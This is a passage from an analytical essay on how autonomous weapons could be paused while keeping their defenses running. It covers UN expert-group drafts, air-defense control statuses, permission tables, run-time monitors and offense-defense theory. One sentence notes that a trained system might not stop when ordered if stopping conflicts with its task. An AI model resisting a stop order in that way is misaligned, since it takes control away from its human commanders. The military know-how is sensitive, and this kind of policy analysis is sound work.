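Governments have also been discussing rules for autonomous weapons under the CCW, which also contains the landmine figures. A group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) spent three years on a set of elements for a possible agreement. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a late draft of those elements dated December 18, includes a clause under which states should ensure that these weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralize themselves.

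The clause is loose in several ways. It uses "should", which falls short of an obligation. The "and/or" would permit a weapon that nobody can call back, as long as it eventually destroyed itself. "Timely" has no figure attached, unlike the limits of one hour for drifting mines and 30 and 120 days for scattered ones. The self-destruct option, which also appears in the landmine protocol, suits a missile or an expendable drone but makes little sense for a gun on the deck of a crewed ship.

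The same draft recommends limits on a weapon's types of targets, area, duration and number of autonomous engagements. A limit on duration also sets a default, because a strike boat with a two-hour limit stops after two hours even if no order reaches it. The same limit on a point-defense gun could end the ship's protection during a pause, unless someone on board extended the limit.

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft that circulated only the day before. In a transcript from the preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complains that a few delegations made many changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. In another United Nations transcript, Greece accepts the new phrase "control and human judgment" but prefers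 the earlier wording. The December clause on deactivation is therefore a draft, and its details may differ from those agreed.

During the final session the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, also put on record that the group's description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. This is according to the United Nations transcript, which was produced by speech-recognition software. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but did not adopt them. A point-defense gun that can choose and engage targets by itself is therefore not exempt for being defensive. A strike boat whose software has temporarily lost permission to fire would presumably also remain an autonomous weapon, since it still has the capability. The American exemptions from senior review, by contrast, depend on how the department intends to use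 the weapon.

Shortly before the group adopted the report, Turkey stated for the record that it understood paragraph 36D not to preclude autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had already authorized, "including for self-protection and navigation." The reference to parameters suggests that the paragraph derives from another clause in the December draft, which says a weapon shouldn't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. If so, Turkey meant that a drone may protect itself within its orders, not that it may ignore a command to deactivate.

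That is the closest these UN discussions come to a defense-preserving default, but it is one government's interpretation, and it would allow self-protection without requiring it. Turkey also insisted that the elements create no new legal obligations.

### What governments agreed in November

The CCW's Review Conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that governments gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". A majority supported binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them.

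The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome, pointing to a resolution from the month before in which 163 states had called for negotiations. In a working paper for the experts' final session, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to military objectives by nature. Automatic defense against missiles could continue under such a treaty because an incoming missile is a military objective by nature, but a gun that automatically fired at a boarding party would be banned because it targets people.

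For now, the duty to make these weapons stoppable comes from national policy and the existing law of war. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. The United States and Turkey are not parties to the protocol, though both accept that the law of war governs the use of autonomous weapons. The requirement depends on somebody noticing the mistake, and it does not address a pause that stops an otherwise lawful attack.

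### What a halted weapon must keep doing

Suppose South's engineers have to follow both the 2023 directive and the December UN draft. Point defense that shuts down whenever the circuit breaker trips could comply, and so could point defense that keeps firing at missiles under a sailor's supervision. The rules would give the engineers grounds to reject a gun that nobody can switch off, but no grounds to reject one that shuts down while two missiles are in the air.

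The duty to keep defending falls on people. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2005 standing rules of engagement give unit commanders both the right and the obligation to defend their units. Self-defense clauses in ceasefires rest on a similar idea. A captain who receives a pause order can apply that obligation to the situation at hand, but no rule discussed here specifies how much self-defense engineers should build into an uncrewed boat.

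One reason to leave this open is that the right default varies from weapon to weapon. Another is that a general duty to keep defenses running would give governments an excuse to exempt almost anything from a pause. But if each navy chooses privately, an opponent can't learn from the published rules which functions will keep running during a pause. Separately, a system that learned its behavior through training might not stop when ordered to, for example if stopping conflicts with the task it was trained to complete.

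The rules also leave unclear how much of a weapon a stop command covers. The American directive refers to deactivating functions, but the UN draft refers to deactivating the whole autonomous weapon system, which it describes as a combination of one or more weapons and other components. On a modern warship, the same combat system may direct both anti-ship missiles and the interceptors that shoot down incoming missiles. If the navy and its opponent treat the combat system and all its missiles as one weapon, an order to deactivate it would stop both the ship's offense and its defense.

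## Suspending some functions and keeping others

Air defenders already have a way to restrict what a weapon may shoot at without switching it off. Their commander sets a weapons control status, for which the U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) gives three levels taken from joint US doctrine:

- Under weapons free, units may fire at any target they haven't positively identified as friendly.
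- Under weapons tight, the normal status, they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile under the rules of engagement.
- Under weapons hold, they may fire only in self-defense or when a proper higher authority orders it.

Weapons hold is the closest thing in current practice to a defense-preserving default. A battery under weapons hold can keep its radar on and its missiles loaded, because the Army sets readiness separately. The readiness scale runs from state 5, when crews are resting or repairing equipment, to state 1, when they are firing or about to fire, and a battery can be at state 1 while under weapons hold. A pause modeled on weapons hold would therefore change what a force may do without reducing its readiness.

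Commanders can set the status separately for each weapon system, block of airspace or type of aircraft, according to *ATP 3-01.8*, a US Army manual on how ground units defend themselves against air attack. For example, South could go to weapons hold for drones and stay at weapons tight for missiles.

### What self-defense covers

The right of self-defense applies under all three statuses, but the manuals differ on whom it covers. *ATP 3-01.8* extends it to the unit and "other forces in their vicinity." The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a non-binding advisory, warns that self-defense "may or may not extend to defense of others" and refers commanders to the special instructions for each operation.

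A captain who is unsure which ships to protect can ask, but software needs a list. If the list for each of South's ships contains only that ship, a missile heading for a neighboring ship may fly past interceptors that could have stopped it. If each list contains all ten ships, every ship can fire across a much larger area and has more chances to hit the wrong thing.

The software also needs a trigger. Under *ATP 3-01.8*, units may defend themselves against a hostile act or "demonstrated hostile intent", which a sailor might infer from the way a drone is flying. South's engineers have to turn this into something a sensor can measure. Suppose the trigger is any object that approaches faster than 200 meters a second and will pass within 500 meters of a protected ship. That would include North's missiles, which fly at 300 meters a second, but not an attack drone flying at 50. If the engineers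 lower the minimum speed to include the drone, the gun will also shoot at a scout drone that strays too close, which is how the crisis in the strait began.

### A table of permissions

Weapons control statuses apply only to air defense, so a navy that wanted to pause a whole force would have to extend them to its strike boats and jammers. In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, independent researcher Burak Oktenli offers a useful term, "permission state", for the set of actions a weapon's software may carry out without fresh human input.

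The table below shows invented permission states for either group in the strait. The first three columns use the names of the air defense statuses, and the last shows a complete shutdown.

| Function | Free | Tight | Hold | Full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Anywhere in the strait | Anywhere in the strait | No closer to the other group | Uncrewed boats stop their engines |
| Sense | On | On | On | Off |
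| Track | On | On | On | Off |
| Jam | Any radar or radio link not known to be friendly | Hostile radars and radio links | Only the homing radar of an incoming missile | Off |
| Intercept incoming weapons | Anything not identified as friendly | Anything identified as hostile | Only weapons heading for a ship on the protected list | Off |
| Fire at launch platforms | Yes | Only at a platform that has fired | No | No |
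| Strike | Any military target in the assigned area | Only targets an officer has approved | No | No |
| Own strike missiles in flight | Continue | Continue | Turn away or self-destruct, if a command can reach them | The same, before the data links shut down |
| Own interceptors in flight | Continue | Continue | Continue against incoming weapons; otherwise turn away or self-destruct | Miss, if they rely on the ship's radar |

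Most choices in the hold column are simple, but two need explaining. The first is the ban on firing at launch platforms. If a North strike boat has fired two missiles and has more on board, sinking it may be the best protection South has, and South's admiral would call that defense. The U.S. Army, however, separates air and missile defense, which deals with the threat in the air, from "attack operations," which destroy aircraft, launch platforms and supporting infrastructure before or after launch. The table follows that division because firing a missile at a boat is the same act whatever the motive, although whether "offensive" and "defensive" can be distinguished in general is a harder question.

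The second is jamming. The U.S. Air Force counts a jammer that protects an airfield or a carrier group as point defense, alongside antiaircraft missiles. A jammer can protect South's ship by blinding the homing radar in the nose of an incoming missile. It can also block the radio link between the missile and the boat that launched it, which prevents North from calling the missile back. So the hold column allows the first kind of jamming and bans the second. This only works if South's equipment can do one without the other, for instance because the two signals use different frequencies.

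*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an advance control directive, which could be used to settle such a table before the ships sail. It is modeled on the directives patients write to set out what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Before signing one, commanders would work with the system in simulations that slow down fast engagements enough for people to examine each decision. Devitt offers a method and doesn't specify limits for any particular weapon. A directive for the strait would mostly consist of the hold column, plus the list of protected ships and the definition of an incoming weapon.

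### Weapons already in flight

Air defenders have separate orders for individual engagements, which differ in what happens to missiles already in flight. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop an engagement, and crews must also divert or destroy missiles in flight if technically possible. "Cease fire" stops further shots at a target but lets missiles in flight continue. Crews normally receive it when two units are shooting at the same aircraft and one is enough.

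"Hold fire" is the stronger order, although "ceasefire" sounds stronger in everyday speech. If North's admiral sent "cease fire" in the technical sense, the boats would stop launching, but the two missiles already in flight would go on to hit South's ships. These air defense orders were never meant to cover strike missiles, so a pause needs an equivalent of "hold fire" for them.

*ATP 3-01.8* also lists an order called "engage hold", which applies only to the Patriot and THAAD missile defense systems. It prevents a system in automatic mode from engaging a particular target, but missiles already in flight continue. Crews can therefore already exempt one target from automatic engagement and leave the rest of the system's defenses on.

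When the breaker trips in the strait, North's missiles are 60 seconds and 18 kilometers from South's ships. Whether they can be stopped depends on what North's engineers chose as the default for a missile that hears nothing. There are two simple options:

- The missile continues unless it receives an abort command. If South is jamming North's links, the command doesn't arrive and the missile hits or misses as if there were no pause.
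- The missile aborts unless it keeps receiving a signal to continue. The pause then works even if the link fails, but South can defeat every missile North fires, in any battle, by jamming the signal.

A navy that expects to fight through jamming will want the first option. Choosing the second means giving up a lot, though a navy that mostly worries about accidental war might accept it for some of its missiles.

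Interceptors have the opposite problem, because a full stop could waste those South had already fired at North's missiles. Some antiaircraft missiles home in on radar energy that the ship bounces off the target, and they miss if the ship's radar is turned off. Even in a complete shutdown, the force has to abort strike missiles before it closes the data links, and leave the radar on until the last interceptor has finished.

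### Units that miss the order

A strike boat behind a headland may not receive the pause order. Air defense units have a rule for losing contact with headquarters, a condition they call "autonomous operations" even though the unit may be entirely human. The rules of engagement in force when contact is lost stay in force until it returns, but according to *ATP 3-01.8*, changes already scheduled still take effect on time.

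That exception is useful for a pause. If both navies agree in the morning to go to hold at 18:00, a boat that loses its link at 17:40 can still do so on time. An unscheduled order can't reach that boat, but a limit on duration, like the one in the UN draft, still works. If permission to strike expires after ten minutes unless an officer renews it over the link, a boat that loses contact goes to hold within ten minutes.

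A ten-minute permission is too long to help in the strait, where missiles cross in 100 seconds. A ten-second permission would be short enough, but brief interference would then repeatedly disarm the boats. The missiles involve the same trade-off, except that with an expiring permission a navy can choose a duration between the extremes.

### Making software obey the table

The software that picks targets may be too complicated for engineers to prove that it always stays within its permissions. One answer is run-time assurance, in which a simpler program monitors the complicated one as it runs and overrides it before it breaks a limit.

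The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 article. Crenshaw (2008) explains that the system switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one, to combine the features of the first with the safety of the second. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides based on Sha's, shows the third part, a safety check that decides when to fall back to the simple, high-assurance controller.

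For example, a company might use a fast new sorting program that nobody can fully verify and keep a slow old one that engineers have proved correct. A small checker tests whether the new program's output is in order with nothing missing. If the output is wrong or late, the old program sorts the list. The company always gets a correct list, however bad the new program is, and usually gets it quickly.

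*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's presentation of Sha's 2001 article, reports Sha's conclusion that a simple, dependable core matters most for reliability, more than how different the redundant parts are. A weapon could rely on such a core instead of on a vote among three separately designed target-recognition programs.

A boat needs one more step than a sorting program, because it can't take back a movement after a checker rejects it. The fallback has to take over while there is still room to stop. Suppose the hold column bars North's boats from crossing a line 10 kilometers from South's ships. Let *s* be the distance a boat needs to stop, *v* its speed, *t* the time between checks and *e* the possible error in its position. The simple controller has to take over when the distance to the line is no more than

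*s* + *v* × *t* + *e*

With a stopping distance of 400 meters, a speed of 15 meters a second, one check a second and a position error of 100 meters, the controller has to take over at 515 meters. If jamming increases the position error to 1,000 meters, the controller has to take over at 1,415 meters. The margin therefore grows automatically with the position error. The engineers need to verify only the brakes, the checker and the error estimate, and can leave the rest of the boat's software unverified.

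The same approach suits launchers. A small program between the targeting software and the launcher can check whether the current permission state allows a strike, and withhold power from the firing circuit if it doesn't. The targeting software can keep proposing strikes, but the launcher won't fire. The program can also keep a log. In an earlier 2026 article, Oktenli calls for an enforcement layer that program offices can require, testers can exercise and investigators can examine afterward.

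But the sorting example works because checking a list is much easier than sorting it. Checking whether a boat has crossed a line or whether strikes are permitted is also easy. Checking that a radar contact is a missile and not a civilian aircraft is about as hard as identifying it, and a checker that could do it well would no longer be simple. Simplex can therefore enforce most of the hold column for strike boats, where the fallback is to do nothing, but it can do less for point defense. South's engineers could give the gun a simple fallback that fires at anything fast and close. This would keep the ship protected if the complicated software failed, but it would be worse at sparing aircraft.

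### Getting permissions back

A weapon can also lose permissions because its information has degraded, even if nobody has ordered a pause. In the Modern War Institute article, Oktenli imagines a loitering munition, a drone that circles while it looks for something to attack. Its data link drops, its satellite navigation becomes unreliable and smoke obscures its sensors, so it correctly holds fire. Then one of these problems eases (for example, it gets a clean position update), and the software restores full permission.

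Oktenli objects that one good reading after a run of bad ones is weak evidence that the problem is over, and that an enemy who can produce such a reading can choose when the weapon is allowed to fire. He wants weapons to lose permissions immediately and regain them slowly. Otherwise a weapon whose readings hover around a threshold will keep switching between states, which he calls permission flapping. Engineers prevent this in physical systems with hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching on and off. For example, a thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 won't keep switching it on and off when the temperature hovers around 20.

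He gives no numbers, so this example of the effect uses invented ones. Suppose a weapon starts with permission to engage and, once a second, scores its confidence in a target's identity from 0 to 1. Under one rule, it has permission whenever the score is at least 0.90. Under the other, it loses permission as soon as the score falls below 0.90 and regains it only after three successive scores of at least 0.95.

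| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Single threshold | On | Off | On | Off | On | On | On | On |
| Slow recovery | On | Off | Off | Off | Off | Off | Off | On |

With a single threshold, permission to fire switches four times. The weapon is allowed to fire for one second at the third reading because that reading, 0.91, passes, even though the readings before and after it fail. With slow recovery, permission switches twice and returns at the eighth reading.

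A side effect of the slow rule is that permission depends on past readings as well as the current one. A score of 0.93 was enough for permission at the first reading, but 0.96 isn't enough at the sixth. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026), a study of similar rules in software agents, notes the same effect, which arises because the system carries its record forward. Two of North's boats could sit side by side with identical readings while only one is allowed to fire. An officer could tell them apart only from the display of permitted actions that the 2023 directive requires.

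The delay also costs six seconds. That hardly matters to a strike boat, but South's gun has less than seven seconds to engage a missile, so the same rule could leave it silent for nearly the whole engagement. Oktenli accepts that a short-range defense facing a mass attack needs a different rule from a loitering munition near civilians. He therefore proposes a process in four parts instead of one number:

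1. Before the weapon enters service, engineers and reviewers specify what must be true for each kind of action, from navigating and tracking to engaging a target.
2. A mandatory failure removes permission immediately, and recovery requires evidence that lasts. Independent corroboration or a fresh decision by an operator can also count, so the gun could recover as soon as its camera and radar agree.
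3. A restored permission is tied to the evidence that earned it. If the target track, navigation data or software version changes before the shot, the permission lapses.
4. Testers attack the recovery rule itself. They plot the weapon's permissions over time while they jam and deceive it, and look for permissions that return too early.

*Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) supports the third part by proving that, if conditions keep changing, autonomous software that doesn't recheck its permission at the moment of acting will eventually act on permission that is no longer valid. The proof is short because it assumes that conditions change enough to invalidate the permission, so it mainly makes the danger explicit. The paper's proposed protocol is more useful here because it can restrict what the system may do, instead of halting it, when permission is only partly valid.

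On the fourth part, Oktenli points out that the Defense Department's testing manual already calls for tests under electronic attack and in degraded states, but he finds no explicit requirement to measure the permission state over time.

His rule covers permissions lost through bad evidence, but an ordered pause needs an additional safeguard. A strike boat should be able to fire only if its orders allow it and its evidence is good enough. If North's admiral has ordered a hold, neither perfect sensor data nor a restored link should lift it. The boat should wait for a new order that it can verify came from North.

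### The sanctuary objection

If a weapon loses permissions when its sensors or links degrade, an enemy can jam it continuously and operate safely while it is restricted. Oktenli raises this objection himself and has two replies. The first is that leaving permissions unchanged doesn't defeat the jamming. The weapon would still be unable to identify targets, but it would be allowed to fire.

Designers should also plan a minimum set of useful functions that survive a pause, a form of graceful degradation. A weapon that may no longer engage can still navigate, sense, maintain a track, relay data, change position or return to a set area. It should lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. For example, it might keep permission to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, but require outside confirmation for other kinds.

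The first reply seems right, but the second only partly answers the objection. An enemy who jams a loitering munition to avoid being hit has succeeded if the munition flies home, even if it relays useful data on the way. The sanctuary gained from jamming shrinks only to the extent that the onboard sensors are good enough to still allow some attacks.

Slow recovery can also let an enemy maintain the sanctuary with less jamming. Under the invented rule of three good readings in a row, an enemy who spoils every third reading keeps the permission off indefinitely. Under the single threshold, the same jamming would remove it only a third of the time. Oktenli notes that intermittent interference can cost less and be harder to locate than continuous jamming, and argues from this against restoring permissions too quickly, but the same point also counts against restoring them too slowly. A rule that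 accepted eight good readings out of ten would resist occasional pulses better but would also be easier to deceive.

How much jamming harms a paused force depends on which function it affects. Strikes are already suspended, so jamming that removes the evidence needed to permit them does little harm until the pause ends. But if jamming removes permission to intercept incoming missiles, a ship could be sunk. South's engineers would therefore want the gun's permission to depend on sensors that North can't easily disrupt at the same time, such as a radar and an infrared camera, and not on any radio link.

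## Whether offensive and defensive functions can be separated

Under the hold column of the permission table for the strait, South's ships may shoot at North's missiles but not at the boat that fired them. A force that wants to stop its offense and keep its defense needs a rule like this for every launcher, radar and jammer it owns. The case that clean rules exist has three premises:

1. Engineers can label each function by what it acts on, so that shooting at a missile counts as defense and shooting at a ship counts as offense.
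2. Software can suspend functions by label, so that one command stops everything offensive and nothing else.
3. The functions that keep running add nothing to an attack.

If all of this were true, South could keep its guns and radars on through a pause, and North would have no reason to object.

### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why it matters whether offense can be told from defense. In a security dilemma, many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, even if it has no wish to attack them. A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering the neighbors. But Britain before the First World War needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and the same navy could raid coasts and cut off colonies.

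The dilemma is worst when a state that holds back would suffer badly if its rival didn't. A state that can survive being cheated can afford to wait and see what the other side does. Some invented numbers show how this affects South's admiral, who has to decide whether to pause without knowing whether North will. Count South's losses on a scale from 0 to 10:

- If both sides pause, South loses nothing.
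- If South attacks while North is paused, South loses 2.
- If both attack, South loses 6.
- If South has switched everything off and North attacks, South loses 10.

Let *p* be the chance that North pauses. South expects to lose less by pausing when

10 × (1 − *p*) < 2 × *p* + 6 × (1 − *p*)

which requires *p* to be more than two-thirds. If South keeps its point defense on while paused, and this cuts the loss from 10 to 7, *p* only has to be more than one-third. So a defense-preserving default lets South pause with much less trust in North. Jervis adds a warning, though. A state that becomes very hard to hurt has less to fear if cooperation breaks down, which leaves its neighbors with "few hostages for its good behavior."

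How severe the dilemma is depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage, and on whether forces built for one look different from forces built for the other. Jervis combines these into four possible worlds:

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive forces look the same | Peaceful states arm like aggressors, and striking first pays. Europe before 1914 came close to this. | States threaten each other to some extent, but all of them can be fairly safe. Most of history has been like this. |
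| Offensive and defensive forces look different | Peaceful states can arm without threatening anyone, but an aggressor may still win. | Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors give themselves away by buying them. |

He thinks that a defensive advantage only eases the dilemma, but that a clear difference between offensive and defensive forces nearly abolishes it. Peaceful states could then recognize each other by what they buy and agree to ban the weapons most useful for attack. They could also count on warning if a neighbor began to build such weapons.

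That warning depends on weapons purchases taking time and being hard to hide, whereas permission to fire can be changed quickly and secretly. North's strike boats stay in the water with their missiles on board, and software can restore their permission to fire within a second of the admiral's order. Even if everyone agreed on what to label offensive and defensive, the labels would be less useful for a pause than for a disarmament treaty.

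### Whether anyone can classify a weapon

Diplomats spent much of the disarmament talks between the world wars trying to agree on which weapons were offensive and which were defensive. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought it was hopeless, because whether a weapon looks offensive depends on which end of it you are facing. The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that many cases can be clear even if the boundary is blurred. Jervis mostly agrees with Simon. For him, the essence of defense is keeping the other side out of your territory, so a purely defensive weapon is one that can do this without being able to enter theirs. Forts, fixed guns and anything else that can't move qualify. Short-range aircraft and antiaircraft missiles are ambiguous because they can advance with an army. He finds naval forces particularly hard to classify, which is a problem for the strait.

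His clearest example is nuclear weapons. A missile in a silo can destroy the other side's missiles in their silos, so building more makes the other side less safe. A missile on a submarine is of little use against other submarines, so each side could build as many as it liked without threatening the other's. The offensive equipment here is whatever hunts submarines, and a peaceful state could do without it. But navies also study submarine hunting to learn how well their own submarines can hide, and they hunt ordinary submarines to protect shipping.

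Later scholars were harsher. Jack Levy argued in 1984 that writers used "the offense-defense balance" to mean several different things, including how easily an army can take territory, what its weapons are like and how much it gains by striking first. A claim that holds for one of these meanings may not hold for another. *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones, 2001) also reports attempts to test whether the balance predicts who wins battles and how often wars happen. The researchers who ran these tests concluded that the theory failed.

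Lynn-Jones had answered the standard criticisms in a 1995 article, including the objection that nobody can classify weapons, and he still found many of them unpersuasive. But he now thought that scholars should stop looking for a single definition of the offense-defense balance. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann had proposed one in 1998 that avoids classifying weapons. They divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the defender's forces. An analyst can then ask whether a new weapon raises or lowers that ratio once both sides have it. This may help a government decide what to buy, but it doesn't help an engineer who has to list the functions to switch off.

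Jervis's discussion of tanks suggests a more practical test. Good use of French tanks might have stopped the German invasion of 1940, so tanks can defend. But France needed tanks only because Germany had them. Germany would have needed them even if France had none, because it had no other way through the French lines. The equivalent test for a pause is whether a function would be useful against an opponent who never fired. A strike missile or a radar would be, but a gun that can hit only incoming missiles would not.

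### Weapons with more than one job

US Navy ships fire the Standard Missile-6 (SM-6) at aircraft, at cruise missiles and at ballistic missiles in the last part of their flight. In a January 2016 test, the Navy also sank a decommissioned frigate, the USS Reuben James, with one. The missile has its own radar for the final approach and can home in on ships as well as aircraft. Its warhead weighs roughly 60 kilograms, much less than that of a typical antiship missile, but the missile arrives at several times the speed of sound and could wreck a ship's radars even if the ship stayed afloat.

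The SM-6 can't be labeled simply offensive or defensive, but each use of it can be labeled according to the target. South could allow an SM-6 to engage an incoming missile but not a ship. The small program that controls power to the launcher would then have to check the target as well as the missile being launched. Speed usually distinguishes the two kinds of target, because warships rarely exceed 20 meters a second and North's missiles fly at 300.

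A rule in South's software that barred the SM-6 from slow surface targets would protect North's crewed ships, but it would also protect any explosive boats North sent. These uncrewed boats, which Ukraine has used to sink Russian warships, are both vessels and munitions, and they travel at little more than 20 meters a second. South would have to rely on its guns to stop them.

Interceptor drones raise a similar problem on land. Ukraine uses small, cheap ones to ram Russian attack drones or explode beside them, but the same drone could dive into a truck. A pilot flying it can decide not to. If the drone chooses targets by itself, whether it counts as defensive depends on its target-recognition software.

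### The Aegis Ashore dispute

Governments have argued for years about whether software can limit a launcher to defensive use. Aegis Ashore is a land-based version of the Aegis combat system, which the United States put in Romania and Poland to intercept ballistic missiles. Its interceptors sit in a launcher of the Mk 41 type, a block of vertical cells that each hold a missile. On American warships, cells of this type also hold the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that hits targets on land.

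That was a problem because the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet (later Russian) ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, along with their launchers. The treaty did not cover sea-launched missiles. In 2017 the Russian Foreign Ministry called the launcher in Romania "undeniably a grave violation," in a statement quoted by the Arms Control Association. The ministry argued that the launcher was similar to the one on ships and could therefore fire Tomahawks.

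The State Department replied that December that the site "lacks the software, fire control hardware, support equipment, and other infrastructure" to launch such missiles, according to DefenseMirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty*. Brian McKeon, a Pentagon official, had already conceded that the system "may look a lot like the system on a cruiser," but said that nobody had tested it with a Tomahawk and that it couldn't fire one, according to Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty*. Each site was to hold 24 SM-3 interceptors.

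Critics in the United States took Russia's complaint seriously. The Nation's *Is Russia Solely to Blame for Violations of the INF Treaty?* argued that the changes needed to fire cruise missiles were fairly simple. An article in Peace Magazine claimed that the installed components were the same as those on warships, which would leave software as the only difference. The American reply lists missing hardware as well as software, and an inspection could settle this factual disagreement.

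The INF Treaty lapsed on August 2, 2019. Sixteen days later, the United States fired a Tomahawk more than 500 kilometers from a Mk 41 launcher on San Nicolas Island, California (Dahlgren 2019, *US Conducts Post-INF Ground-Launched Missile Test*). The Federation of American Scientists thought the launcher looked bolted to a semi-trailer and would not have been difficult to assemble at short notice. The Pentagon said the system differed from the one in Romania, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *U.S. Tests First Ground-Launched Cruise Missile Since INF Withdrawal*. The test made Russia's worry more plausible by showing that a Mk 41 on land can launch a Tomahawk, though it didn't show that the crew in Romania could have done so. In January 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine, Washington offered to discuss a way for Russia to confirm that the sites held no Tomahawks, according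 to a document published by El País.

The American description of Aegis Ashore as defensive may have been accurate throughout, but the United States and Russia were also arguing about how quickly that could change. By the American account, someone would have had to bring in missiles, equipment and software before the site could launch strikes. A paused warship already has strike missiles in its cells and the software to fire them, so it could strike as soon as it was ordered to. South's assurance to North would therefore be weaker than the one Russia rejected.

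Software can still suspend functions by label when a weapon has only one purpose. It can easily block the firing of any cell that contains a Tomahawk, because the Tomahawk has no defensive use against incoming missiles. For weapons like the SM-6, which have both offensive and defensive uses, the separation is only as reliable as the software's identification of the target.

### Shooting at the source

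Counter-battery fire is artillery fire at the enemy's guns. A radar tracks a shell for a few seconds, and a computer works out from its path where it came from and where it will land. Suppose the radar detects a shell 1,000 meters up, still climbing at 140 meters a second and moving forward at 200. Without air resistance, and on level ground, the shell is at ground level when

1,000 + 140 × *t* − 4.9 × *t*² = 0

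where *t* is the time in seconds from the moment of detection. The equation has two solutions, *t* = −5.9 and *t* = 34.5. The negative one is when the gun fired, from a point about 1.2 kilometers behind the shell. The positive one is when the shell will land, about 6.9 kilometers ahead. A crew needs the landing point to warn people or to decide whether to use an interceptor, and it needs the firing point to destroy the gun. A radar that can measure one can measure the other.

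A pause can still stop the howitzers and leave the interceptors on, since these are different weapons, but the enemy's gun then survives. If the defenders have 40 interceptors and fire two at each shell, they run out after 20 shells. Shelling the gun is then their only remaining defense, and they will resent a rule under which it counts as an attack.

The same air defense weapon can serve both offensive and defensive functions. Patriot batteries normally defend cities and bases, but Ukrainian crews have also used them for ambushes. They move a radar and some launchers close to the front, fire when aircraft come within range, and leave before the Russians can strike back. In May 2023 Russia lost several aircraft in one day over its Bryansk region, and Ukrainian officials later credited a Patriot.

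Moving an air-defense battery forward lets the same missile reach farther into enemy airspace. If an interceptor can reach 150 kilometers, a battery 100 kilometers behind the border covers 50 kilometers of enemy airspace, and a battery 20 kilometers behind it covers 130. Using that extra reach to ambush aircraft can also be good defense. Russian aircraft release glide bombs from tens of kilometers away, and shooting down one aircraft is often more practical than shooting down every bomb it drops. The same shot therefore protects a town and destroys an aircraft over its own country. Labels based on what a function acts on can forbid such a shot, but they would then also forbid one of the best defenses against glide bombs.

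### Radars, networks and jammers

The premise that retained functions add nothing to an attack is weakest for sensors. A ship's radar can see roughly as far as the horizon, which for an antenna *h*₁ meters high and a target *h*₂ meters high is about

4.1 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) kilometers

The radar horizon is about 37 kilometers when the antenna and the other ship's superstructure are both 20 meters above the water. The two groups in the strait are 30 kilometers apart, so a radar that stays on to detect missiles can also track the ships that South's missiles would hit.

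If the groups were 100 kilometers apart, offensive and defensive functions would be easier to separate. Neither side's ships could see the other's, so aiming a strike missile would require a scout drone or another outside source. South could cut the drone's feed to its strike boats and keep its radars on. But the drone also gives warning of incoming missiles. A ship's radar detects a missile about 28 kilometers away if it is flying five meters above the water, which is some 90 seconds before it hits. A drone at 1,000 meters could see the same missile soon after launch, more than five minutes before it hits. If South grounded the drone to reassure North, it would lose most of that warning time.

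Cutting only the feed is a reasonable compromise, and software can do it. But leaving the sensors on preserves much of the work of preparing an attack, because South's crews would still have an up-to-date picture of North's positions when the pause ended, or whenever they chose to break it. If they switched off their sensors for ten minutes instead, a North ship moving at 15 meters a second could be anywhere within nine kilometers of its last known position, an area of about 250 square kilometers. With the sensors on, South could fire as soon as its launchers had permission.

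US Navy ships can share radar data precise enough for one ship to fire at a target that only another can see. This lets a ship fire at a low-flying missile that is still below the ship's horizon. Similar data could guide an SM-6 missile to an enemy ship. An engineer can block surface tracks from the network and let air tracks through. That would stop most antiship use, but it would also block tracks of drone boats carrying explosives.

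Whether jamming is offensive or defensive depends on which signal it disrupts. The hold column covers a missile's homing radar and radio link, but South could also jam the search radars on North's ships. That could prevent North from aiming at South, but it could also help South's own missiles get through. The target, equipment and signal are the same in both cases, and only South's next action differs. A cautious rule would therefore ban jamming search radars during a pause and accept the loss of protection.

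### Four ways to draw the line

Engineers could base the permissions on the weapon, its target, the place or the trigger.

A weapon-based rule lists which types of weapon stay on during a pause. It is the easiest kind of rule to enforce and the closest to what the interwar diplomats attempted, but it does not work for weapons that can be used for both attack and defense.

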